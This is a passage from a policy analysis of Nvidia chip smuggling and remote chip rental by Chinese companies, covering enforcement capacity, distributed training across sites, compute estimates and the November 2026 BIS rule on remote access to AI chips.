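Company-1 and Megaspeed appear to be different companies. Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025, yet it was still supplying Company-1 that spring and auditing it in August. The two figures also come from different records. Epoch AI based the Supermicro figure on the value of Company-1's purchases, and the Megaspeed figure on the gap between what Megaspeed had imported and what Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. A server that went from Company-1's warehouse to China would normally be counted only in the Supermicro figure. It would be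 counted in both only if Megaspeed had also imported it in its own name before it disappeared.

The overlap is therefore probably small. In the worst case, if every missing Megaspeed chip were also a Supermicro chip, Epoch AI's list would shrink from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. This would affect the estimated total as much as leaving Megaspeed out altogether, a possibility that Epoch AI's published range already covers. The estimate based on Chinese dealers does not use the Megaspeed figure, so it would not change.

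An undercount is at least as likely. Suppose The Information's sources are right about the 240,000 chips, and that these arrived by the end of 2025. Even if they include all of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the Supermicro ones, the two largest entries on the list would still leave out about 110,000 chips worth $3.3 billion. Those chips can't simply be added to Epoch AI's total, because its detection rate already allows for such cases.

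The link between the cases also matters for that rate, because Epoch AI's method treats the list as a sample of all diversions. A sample is less informative if its two largest cases belong to the same network, since investigators who had found one would be more likely to find the other. Networks with no connection to either could be better hidden than these two cases suggest.

### What BIS has to work with

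Inspectors abroad are the scarcest resource. In 2023, BIS had one export control officer in Singapore, who also covered Malaysia and Thailand. All seven of the companies listed in November 2026 are registered in those three countries. BIS agents have no police powers abroad, so they also depend on host governments. They visited Megaspeed in June 2025 together with Singaporean officers.

Money for inspectors would help only up to a point. Someone has to visit soon after delivery, and if the accusations about the replicas are right, the inspector must confirm that the machines work and are the ones the manufacturer sold, as well as count them. For a buyer like Company-1, that means checking thousands of servers and returning later to check again, because the owner could move them after the first inspection. This is one reason for the proposals to have chips report their location.

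Other steps depend more on agreement in Washington than on staff. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. Megaspeed's listing was the first addition since October 2025, according to a Reuters report that Faisal cites. BIS therefore went 13 months without using one of its quickest tools against any company, which a shortage of inspectors does not explain.

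The Commerce and Justice departments said that between the start of the Trump administration and mid-November 2026 they had charged 17 people in six investigations, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. They also said that penalties across all export control cases were 18 times as high as under the previous administration. Punishment may deter others, but it does not bring back the chips, and it reaches only some of those involved. Of the four people now charged in the Supermicro case, two are outside American custody, and the Associated Press reported that Shao is believed to be in China, according to Inquisitr.

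## Whether smuggled chips can make a frontier cluster, and whether smaller ones suffice

The first premise of Amodei's argument is that a frontier system needs millions of advanced chips. Smugglers deliver chips in batches, of different types and to different buyers, so this premise best supports the case for the controls if scattered chips are hard to combine and clusters much smaller than the largest are not worth having.

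CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's national total of chips matters less than whether one Chinese developer can concentrate enough of them. It predicted that China would match American clusters of 100,000 chips by combining smuggled, weakened and Chinese-made chips, and might keep up at 300,000 to 500,000. It expected this approach to fail once a single model required millions of chips. It gives no engineering reason for that failure, so the limit may be the supply of chips more than the difficulty of connecting them.

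### What a buyer of mixed lots loses

Mixing chip generations wastes computing power because an ordinary training run goes only as fast as its slowest chip. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and 10,000 Blackwells, which are about 2.5 times as fast. If every chip gets the same share of the work, the Blackwells spend 60% of their time waiting, and the cluster performs like 20,000 H100s instead of the 35,000 its chips add up to. Engineers can avoid most of this loss by giving the faster chips more work, but they must then tune the software for two kinds of chip with different amounts of memory.

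CNAS found more Chinese listings for single cards than for complete servers, but single cards are a worse purchase because a card in an ordinary connector exchanges data at about a seventh of the speed of the links inside an H100 server. Huawei's chips are harder still to combine with Nvidia's because they need different software. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes how many Chinese teams get around this by running finished models on Huawei chips and saving their Nvidia chips for training.

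Breakdowns also waste a larger share of a cluster's time as the cluster grows. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. The table shows how much of the cluster's time goes into useful training under three arrangements.

| Chips | Whole run stops at each failure | Run continues without the failed chips | Eight groups train separately and share results |
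|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

One failure per chip per year is pessimistic for a well-run cluster. The interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run work out to one per chip every 5.8 years. At that rate, the gigawatt site's 478,000 chips would lose less than 12% of their time under the middle arrangement. If smuggled chips failed six times as often, because of rough transport or poor maintenance, the loss would be between 20% and 31%. A developer could make up for this loss with more chips or a longer run.

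### Nvidia's claim that smuggled datacentres do not pay

Nvidia was much harsher, telling the Financial Times in July 2025 that building datacentres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. It argued that datacentres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products. In 2026 Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in connection with the Supermicro case. Nvidia, which nobody has accused of wrongdoing, then called smuggling a "nonstarter" and said smuggled chips would get no updates either, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reports.

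Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this. If smuggled chips were nearly useless, the case for restricting its sales or making it track its products would be weaker. When Anthropic, which has the opposite interest, warned in 2025 of smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars, an Nvidia spokesperson accused it of telling "tall tales", according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. A later Financial Times investigation found more smuggling than Anthropic had described.

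Black-market prices are better evidence than either company's statements. DIGITIMES reports a price of $420,000 to $490,000 for a server system, 50% above the standard price, and one distributor reportedly sold several hundred. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much for machines they could not use. The same markup on the $26 billion of servers and networking in a gigawatt site would add $13 billion, or about a third of the site's total cost. That might ruin a private company, but a government that wanted the cluster badly enough could pay it.

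Support is a real difficulty. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, whereas elsewhere it usually replaces a defective chip under a warranty of about three years. But BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) found a thriving repair trade there, so owners have at least a partial substitute. (The boom also suggests that a lot of the chips break.)

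None of this proves that anyone has built a frontier cluster from smuggled chips, since many buyers may use their servers one at a time. The strongest evidence is the US official's statement in the Cotton letter that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably gathered in one datacentre. If the official is right, a Chinese developer has run a training cluster of banned chips without Nvidia's support, though it may be far smaller than Colossus 2.

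### Training across distant sites

A developer that cannot gather its chips in one building can use distributed training. In the simplest method, every site keeps a complete copy of the model, and after each step the sites average their gradients, the lists of proposed changes to the parameters. The arithmetic is the same as in a single building, so the model is equally good. Sharing the gradients is difficult because each one contains as many numbers as the model has parameters.

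Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out the extreme case. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange of 32-bit gradients would take about eight days:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

V3's training took about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would last some 5,000 years.

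Large companies solve this with better cables. Google trained its Gemini models across several sites, according to *Multicluster training*, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacentres 1,000 kilometres apart.

The other solution is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), each site trains alone for many steps and then sends only the total change in its parameters. In the original experiments, sites trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. Developers can also send each number in 4 or 8 bits instead of 32, leave out the smallest changes, or send the model in pieces while the chips keep computing.

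Google's latest version also lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. A site that breaks down catches up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that, in simulations with eight datacentres, this needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth instead of 198. Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of two to five gigabits a second.

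Two other results bear directly on smuggled chips. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google chips, with the slowest groups 18% behind the fastest, and added further variation in speed. When every group waited for the others, the cluster did useful work 84% of the time. When none waited, that rose to 100%, but the model's average score on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Waiting briefly for slower groups kept useful work at 100% and raised the score to 55.3. In a separate test, they added chips partway through a run, raising the number of groups from 4 to as many as 16 for part of the time. Training took 38% less time and the model was no worse. A developer whose chips arrive in instalments could use both techniques.

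These experiments were small, however. The models in the mixed-hardware and extra-chip tests had two billion parameters, and the team used thousands of chips and simulated the failures of larger clusters.

Runs over the public internet are bigger, but still far from the frontier. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, took about 6 × 10²² operations; its contributors trained for 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging results. Covenant-72B, which Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes, has 72 billion parameters. About 20 participants with eight Blackwell chips each trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A standard approximation gives the computing power:

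operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³.

That is about a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known training run in 2025. Import AI judged that users would have been pleased with the smaller model in 2023 or 2024. Epoch AI thinks that training a frontier-scale model over the internet is technically feasible and that finding enough chips is the harder problem. Both volunteers and smugglers would face that problem.

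### One gigawatt over ten or twenty sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. A tenth of that power is close to what the gigawatt site in the earlier example uses for its 6,650 racks and 478,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. That site could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, ten times the total used to train Grok 4.

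If the model and its training data both shrink with the square root of the computing power, the model has 23 trillion parameters. By Epoch AI's rule for how many examples to process at once, each step then takes about 8.5 seconds. Suppose the developer accepts a delay of 5%, or 0.42 seconds a step, and places the sites along 2,000 kilometres of fibre. Light needs only 0.01 seconds for that distance, which leaves 0.41 seconds to send the gradient. At 16 bits per parameter, the links must carry

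23 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 0.41 seconds ≈ 0.9 million gigabits per second.

This is more than four times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it is cheap to provide on land. At Epoch AI's American prices, the fibre and its switches would cost around $120 million, or 0.3% of the $38 billion for the site. The number of sites hardly affects the result, because in the usual ring arrangement each site exchanges about one model's worth of data with its neighbours, however many sites there are.

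If the sites instead exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps, and send them while the chips keep working, about 110 gigabits a second is enough. One channel of the fibre in Epoch AI's plan carries 800 gigabits a second.

| | One site | Ten sites | Twenty sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computers at each | 1,000 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| Racks at each | 6,650 | 665 | about 330 |
| Computing power at each | 1.2 million H100e | 120,000 H100e | 60,000 H100e |
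| Link speed, exchange at every step | none needed | 900,000 gigabits/s | 900,000 gigabits/s |
| Link speed, exchange every 100 steps | none needed | 110 gigabits/s | 110 gigabits/s |
| Share of computing power left after rare exchanges, on older results | 100% | 64% | 56% |

The last row extends an estimate by Epoch AI that training with DiLoCo at eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the computing power. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss with eight groups on models of up to nine billion parameters. Nobody has shown which figure holds for a model thousands of times larger. A developer with dedicated fibre between sites can avoid this uncertainty by exchanging gradients at every step instead of using DiLoCo.

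Splitting the run does little to hide it. Sites of 50 megawatts are still well above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection seems to become unreliable. To get below that, the developer would need more than 100 sites and, according to the older results, would lose about 60% of the computing power if the sites exchanged updates rarely. Inside China, the owner doesn't need to hide, but splitting the run still lets the developer use ordinary datacentres with ordinary grid connections and leave chips where they already are.

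A training run spread over smaller sites still needs all 478,000 chips. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) makes this point about Europe, where the chips are scattered over clusters too small for frontier work. Distributed training can pool those chips but doesn't add any. China has more to pool. According to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, the alleged diversions of almost 300,000 H100e equal a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies a legal stock of about 1.1 million H100e. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to 1.8 million, one and a half times the computing power of the gigawatt site.

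Those chips belong to many companies that are already using them. Blablová and Rahman describe a Chinese industry divided among dozens of developers. Since 2022 the government has had a programme to link computing centres, the National Unified Computing Power Network, but its target for 2025 was only 300 exaflops, or about 75,000 H100s by CSIS's conversion. To assemble a frontier run from the existing stock, Beijing would have to take chips from most of its own AI companies for months. So divided ownership is now a bigger obstacle to combining smuggled chips than the difficulty of connecting them.

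### How far a small cluster goes

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. The foundation of Jensen and Lori Huang donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 for about three months and takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. It needs so few operations because the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters (here 23 billion) for each token.

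Eleven racks hold 792 chips, draw less than two megawatts and have the computing power of about 2,000 H100s. The Hao Global plea deal alone accounts for 1,776 H100s that reached China. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, was similar in size to Marin's model and was trained on somewhat less data. One modest diversion of chips is therefore enough for a training run on the scale of V3.

It would not be enough to develop V3 from scratch. DeepSeek used most of its reported 50,000 chips for other work, including the experiments that led to its methods. A developer that copies published methods can skip much of this work. Marin's team used only about 1% as much computing power on a series of smaller trial models as on the final run.

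Three developments let small clusters do more over time. One is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, by a factor of four a year in Amodei's estimate. If the computing needed fell that fast, a model as good as Grok 4 would take about 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train three years later, equal to three Marin runs. The true figure is probably higher, because Amodei's estimate includes savings from cheaper hardware, which don't reduce the number of operations.

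Reinforcement learning also depends much less on having the chips in one place, though spreading them out does not reduce the number needed. Most of the work is generating attempts at a task, which separate machines can do with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2 on attempts from over 800 machines across the internet, and generating them took four times as much computing power as the central training. In early 2025 reinforcement learning was also cheap, and Amodei thought that DeepSeek had produced R1 from V3 for very little. He expected developers to raise their spending on it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

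Distillation saves more, because another company has already trained the stronger model. Suppose a developer collects 10 billion tokens of a leading model's answers and trains a model like Marin's on them. By the formula above, this takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a two-thousandth of Marin's run. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, and that model learns mainly what the leading model can already do. Distillation therefore helps a developer stay close behind the frontier, but helps much less with getting ahead. Export controls on chips can't prevent distillation, because the copying happens through the leading model's ordinary answers.

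### Amodei's reply, and the Chinese models of 2026

Amodei replies that developers spend the savings from efficiency gains on better models. In his invented example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million, but the company with $10 million now builds a better one. A rival with a tenth of the money can use the same method but remains behind.

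The reply is convincing about who leads, and we can use his fourfold figure to estimate by how much. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power, and equally good methods, would take log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years to reach the leader's present level. With a third of the computing power, it would take about 0.8 years. Each doubling of its chips brings it six months closer. By this estimate, smuggling does harm at any scale, because a few hundred thousand extra chips shorten the American lead even if they never amount to a frontier cluster.

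The strongest Chinese models of 2026 are a test of how large a cluster a developer needs to stay near the frontier. DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, if the official in the Cotton letter is right. The Chinese company Zhipu AI trained a recent model on Chinese-made chips, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026). Neither report establishes how much computing power the models took, but Marin's run makes it possible to calculate what different amounts would mean.

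| Training run | Operations | GB200 racks for three months | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 792 |
| Ten times Marin, roughly the scale of GPT-4 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 110 | 7,900 |
| A hundred times Marin | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 1,100 | 79,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,000 | 147,000 |

The last two columns assume that larger runs use their chips no more efficiently than Marin does. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for large companies, they would need about a quarter as many chips. Even at Marin's efficiency, the roughly 80,000 chips in the alleged Supermicro diversion would be enough to train a Chinese model with a hundred times as much computing power as Marin's. A run of Grok 4's size would take about as many Blackwells as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025. The smuggled supply clearly falls short only at the scale of a full gigawatt, ten times that of Grok 4.

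Amodei expected the gap in chips between DeepSeek and its American rivals to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. The gap has grown, and no Chinese site in Epoch AI's ranking comes near Colossus 2. Yet Anthropic itself wrote in 2026 that Chinese developers had stayed close in ability, which it blamed on distillation and foreign datacentres as well as smuggling. Leading may take millions of chips, but a developer can evidently stay close behind with far fewer, at least while it can rent chips abroad and learn from the leader's models.

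### Which aims depend on the largest clusters

Amodei's argument best supports the aim of keeping a lead at the frontier. If the next major advance comes from a training run that requires a gigawatt-class cluster, keeping such clusters out of China secures a period in which only the United States and its allies have the result. Based on his estimate of how fast costs fall, that period lasts a year or two for any one advance.

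Cluster size cannot enforce a permanent ban on a dangerous ability while the computing power needed for any given ability keeps falling. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that, as this requirement falls, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcing an international AI agreement to become unworkable. Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records, and many more buildings could contain one.

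The military aims that BIS gave for the controls depend only partly on large clusters. Bresnick summarizes thousands of Chinese military procurement documents that Georgetown University researchers examined. Many of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, and were for things such as drone swarms, target recognition and software that advises commanders. Target recognition and other work with images often doesn't require advanced chips. Running large language models does require them, but a few servers may be enough for one headquarters or laboratory, and third-party distributors probably supply those servers.

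The armed forces also benefit indirectly by adopting civilian models, and DeepSeek's appear repeatedly in the procurement documents. The quality of the best Chinese model matters for this, so a lead at the frontier has some military value even if the army never owns a large cluster. Bresnick therefore treats the controls as a way to gain time and does not expect them to stop all Chinese military AI.

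Amodei's argument helps least with the aim of limiting how much AI China can use. How many people a company can serve, and how many AI agents it can run for research or hacking, depends on its total stock of chips. Operators can spread that work over as many buildings as they like, so a thousand smuggled chips add as much capacity in a small datacentre as in a large one.

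## Renting chips in other countries instead of smuggling them

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent large numbers of them in Malaysia, Japan or the United States. The size of the cluster was no obstacle, because the chips never had to cross the Chinese border. Premise 4 of Amodei's argument, that China has no other source of the computing power that smugglers fail to deliver, was therefore false until then.

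### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to things that move from one place or user to another. When an engineer in Beijing logs in to a server in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and the engineer receives only the results. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS said that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

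A Chinese company could not avoid the licence requirement by buying the chips and keeping them abroad, because the requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered buyers everywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring. Someone else therefore has to own the chips. Often a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, a cloud company buys the servers, and the Chinese customer rents the chips. The New York Times reported one such arrangement in the Malaysian state of Johor. Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a datacentre belonging to the Malaysian company YTL, according to Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

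Amodei's argument from size does not apply to renting. Larger smuggling orders are harder to hide because they involve more money and hardware, but a company that rents chips does not need to hide either. The American authorities may well notice a rented cluster, as premise 2 requires, but until the rule of November 2026 they usually had no violation to stop.

### The fifth-largest known datacentre

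The clearest example is a campus in Johor Bahru, across the water from Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that it has 473 megawatts of IT power, 584,000 H100e and a total cost of $17.9 billion. It ranks fifth in the world by IT power and has a little over half the computing power of Colossus 2. Its computing power is also close to the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025.

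Builders began clearing the land in June 2023. By the end of 2024, two buildings were running, with 34,000 H100e. Four more had opened by January 2026 and another four by October, bringing the site to its present size. Over those 21 months, its computing power grew seventeenfold. Epoch AI tracked the work using satellite and drone images and the company's statements.

DayOne, the Singapore company that built the campus, did not hide the project. It says Malaysia's investment minister attended the opening ceremony. *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS' Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO* (Cole, 2026) describes DayOne as the overseas unit of the Chinese datacentre company GDS. Its two largest shareholders are the investment firms Coatue and Hillhouse, Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund has also invested, and it plans to list its shares in the United States. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing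 to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company has raised 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion) in bank financing for its Johor sites, half of it from a group of seven banks in October 2026.

Who uses the site is much less clear. Chinese companies rent it, but Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Speedmatrix, a DayOne tenant in Malaysia, rented 18 megawatts, according to *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026). Even if all of that was at Nusajaya, it was less than 4% of the site. So the users of a project well above Amodei's $10 billion can remain unnamed even when everything else about it is public.

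Several customers probably share the campus. Its 584,000 H100e is therefore an upper limit on what any one Chinese developer could use there.

### What single customers have rented

Reports of individual contracts give a better idea of how many chips one company can rent. Noah Tan's article for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), describes several. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a Blackwell model, from a Japanese cloud provider for $1.2 billion. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ByteDance's largest reported contract is with the Malaysian cloud company Aolani for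 about 36,000 B200s in 500 racks, part of a $2.5 billion project, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*.

| Customer | Location | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia (Aolani) | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |

Aolani's cluster has only 8% of the computing power of Colossus 2, but that is enough for a very large training run. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for large companies, roughly 37,000 Blackwells could complete a run on the scale of Grok 4 in three months. If ByteDance's engineers used the chips that efficiently, the company could use about as much computing power to train a model on this one contract as the largest known run of 2025 used.

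Smuggling chips looks like a poor bargain for any Chinese company that can rent them. Tencent's rental contract works out at $80,000 a chip. The servers and networking of a gigawatt-class site cost about $54,000 a chip, and the 50% markup that DIGITIMES found on the black market would raise that to $81,000. For about the same money, Tencent also gets a building, electricity and a provider that can have broken chips repaired under warranty. It has to give the chips back when the contract ends, but customers in the region often reserve them for five to seven years, and several newer generations will have appeared by then.

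Some evidence suggests that renting has helped a developer get close to the frontier. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high as the latest American models on benchmarks. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot in a post of obtaining banned Nvidia chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through a party in Thailand, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The post did not establish how much each source contributed.

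### Estimates of all Chinese renting

Rented computing power is one of the two largest unknowns in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total, along with smuggling. Its range was 600,000 to 1.8 million H100 equivalents.

A newer estimate comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, whose December 2026 report Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, summarizes. It finds that about 13% of China's remote access to American chips comes from datacentres in the United States. Most of that is ByteDance, which will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026. These two figures imply a rough total. If ByteDance made up the whole American share, all Chinese renting would come to

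60,000 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 460,000 Blackwells ≈ 1.15 million H100e.

Other customers in the United States would push the total higher, to about 1.5 million H100e if ByteDance made up three-quarters of the share. The estimate for ByteDance ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so this calculation only gives the order of magnitude. Still, the result falls within ChinaTalk's range, is close to the 1.2 million H100e of a gigawatt-class site, and is nearly twice the median estimate for smuggling.

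King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that Chinese companies would own less than 5% as much computing power as American companies in 2026. Because the American stock is so much larger, renting a modest share of US cloud computing could already be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. By these figures, that would take only 3% of the American total. King presents the 60% increase as a possibility, not a measurement, but the difference in size explains why renting can matter so much to China while hardly showing up in an American cloud company's accounts.

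Premise 4 was therefore false before November 2026. China very probably had another source of computing power about as large as a frontier cluster. However, several companies shared it and it was spread over several countries, so it was not the same as one cluster controlled by one developer.

### How the rule of November 2026 works

BIS was undecided for much of 2026, and the Commerce Department shelved several draft rules, including one to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. In August, after the release of Kimi K3, enforcement staff at BIS began listing the countries where Chinese firms used Nvidia chips remotely, which Stanciuc notes was unusual because the practice was legal. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), BIS announced when the rule came out that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written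 it, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen before. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The central clause requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a datacentre abroad if the sender knows that the datacentre will give companies headquartered in China the use of chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The clause also covers companies headquartered in Macau and the other countries in Group D:5, such as Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so it may approve some.

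Under this rule, BIS makes the licence for the chips depend on who will use them, and renting is still not an export. This partly avoids the doubt over whether BIS may regulate cloud services. The clause also applies to a datacentre that changes its customers later. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local companies and then rents more than the limit to ByteDance, it then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also has no minimum share of American content, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them.

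The limit applies to a single datacentre or to several "linked data centers", meaning networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

Datacentres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable, so they may end up in court.

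Recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show, are exempt, and BIS does not regard them as the same kind of security threat. The exemption matters because Alibaba and ByteDance run some of the largest such systems, on the same kinds of chips that can train a language model. An operator would have to know what its customer is running to distinguish the two uses. Noah Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor this, though they could.

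A second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the sellers file regular reports, which Stan describes as monthly. This exemption covers only the country requirement, so the central clause would still apply if Microsoft or Amazon rented chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer above the 12 million limit.

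The country requirement targets smuggling as well as renting, because a front company in Malaysia now needs a licence before its first order arrives. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the December report, told Fortune that smuggling networks will probably have to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

Another part of the rule tightens the conditions for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and for the firms that package the chips. These companies already had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless they had good evidence otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chips made abroad. The rule also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule.

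### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 95 servers with eight chips each. The same division for newer chips, counted at their 8-bit speeds, gives the figures in the table. Some recent chips may have a higher TPP at 4 bits, in which case even fewer would reach the limit.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the limit | Servers or racks | Power for computers |
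|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 758 | 95 servers | 1.1 MW |
| Blackwell | 39,600 | 303 | 4.2 racks | 0.6 MW |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 1.2 racks | 0.2 to 0.4 MW |

One Rubin rack is just below the limit, and two exceed it. All the contracts described above are far over it. INF Tech's is nearly 8 times the limit, Tencent's about 50 times and ByteDance's with Aolani about 120 times. DayOne Nusajaya as a whole has 770 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries an initial quota of 790 million TPP each, which is 66 times the new limit. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota with roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

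A customer just under the limit cannot train a frontier model in any useful time, but it could train a model like Marin's 535-billion-parameter one. That model needs about 2,000 H100e for three months, so 757 H100s could train a similar one in about eight months. Developers need less computing power for a given ability each year, so customers will be able to do more below a fixed limit, and the number of racks needed for a given ability will keep falling.

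The limit is also far below the size at which outsiders can reliably detect a datacentre. Satellites begin to find sites reliably at ten megawatts, so they could easily miss a one-megawatt datacentre. BIS will have to rely on contracts, payments and network records, and companies abroad hold most of those.

If every operator complied and BIS refused every licence, the rule would end most of the 87% of Chinese renting that takes place outside the United States. That is about a million H100e, based on the rough total above.

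### Datacentres on American soil

The rule does not cover datacentres in the United States. A sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if its parent company is foreign, so BIS has few ways to restrict who uses the chips. Only Congress could clearly give BIS that authority.

ByteDance's estimated 60,000 Blackwells in American datacentres amount to about 150,000 H100e. That is more than its Aolani contract covers and 200 times what a Malaysian operator may now provide without a licence. Some of it may be unrelated to Chinese AI research, since ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business. But the estimate may also be too low. Rogelberg also cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese spending on computing in American datacentres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At the price Tencent paid in Japan, $20 billion would rent 250,000 Blackwells, more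 than the top of the estimated range.

The American share has probably been small because Chinese companies preferred to rent elsewhere. Noah Tan suggests that they wanted to avoid American intelligence agencies, which have more power to collect information inside the United States. The new rule changes their incentives. In May 2026, six months before BIS acted, Tan warned that restricting only foreign datacentres would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American ones, and he argued for restricting both at once. The 13% figure predates the rule, so it may be a poor guide to the American share afterwards.

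### Front companies and small orders

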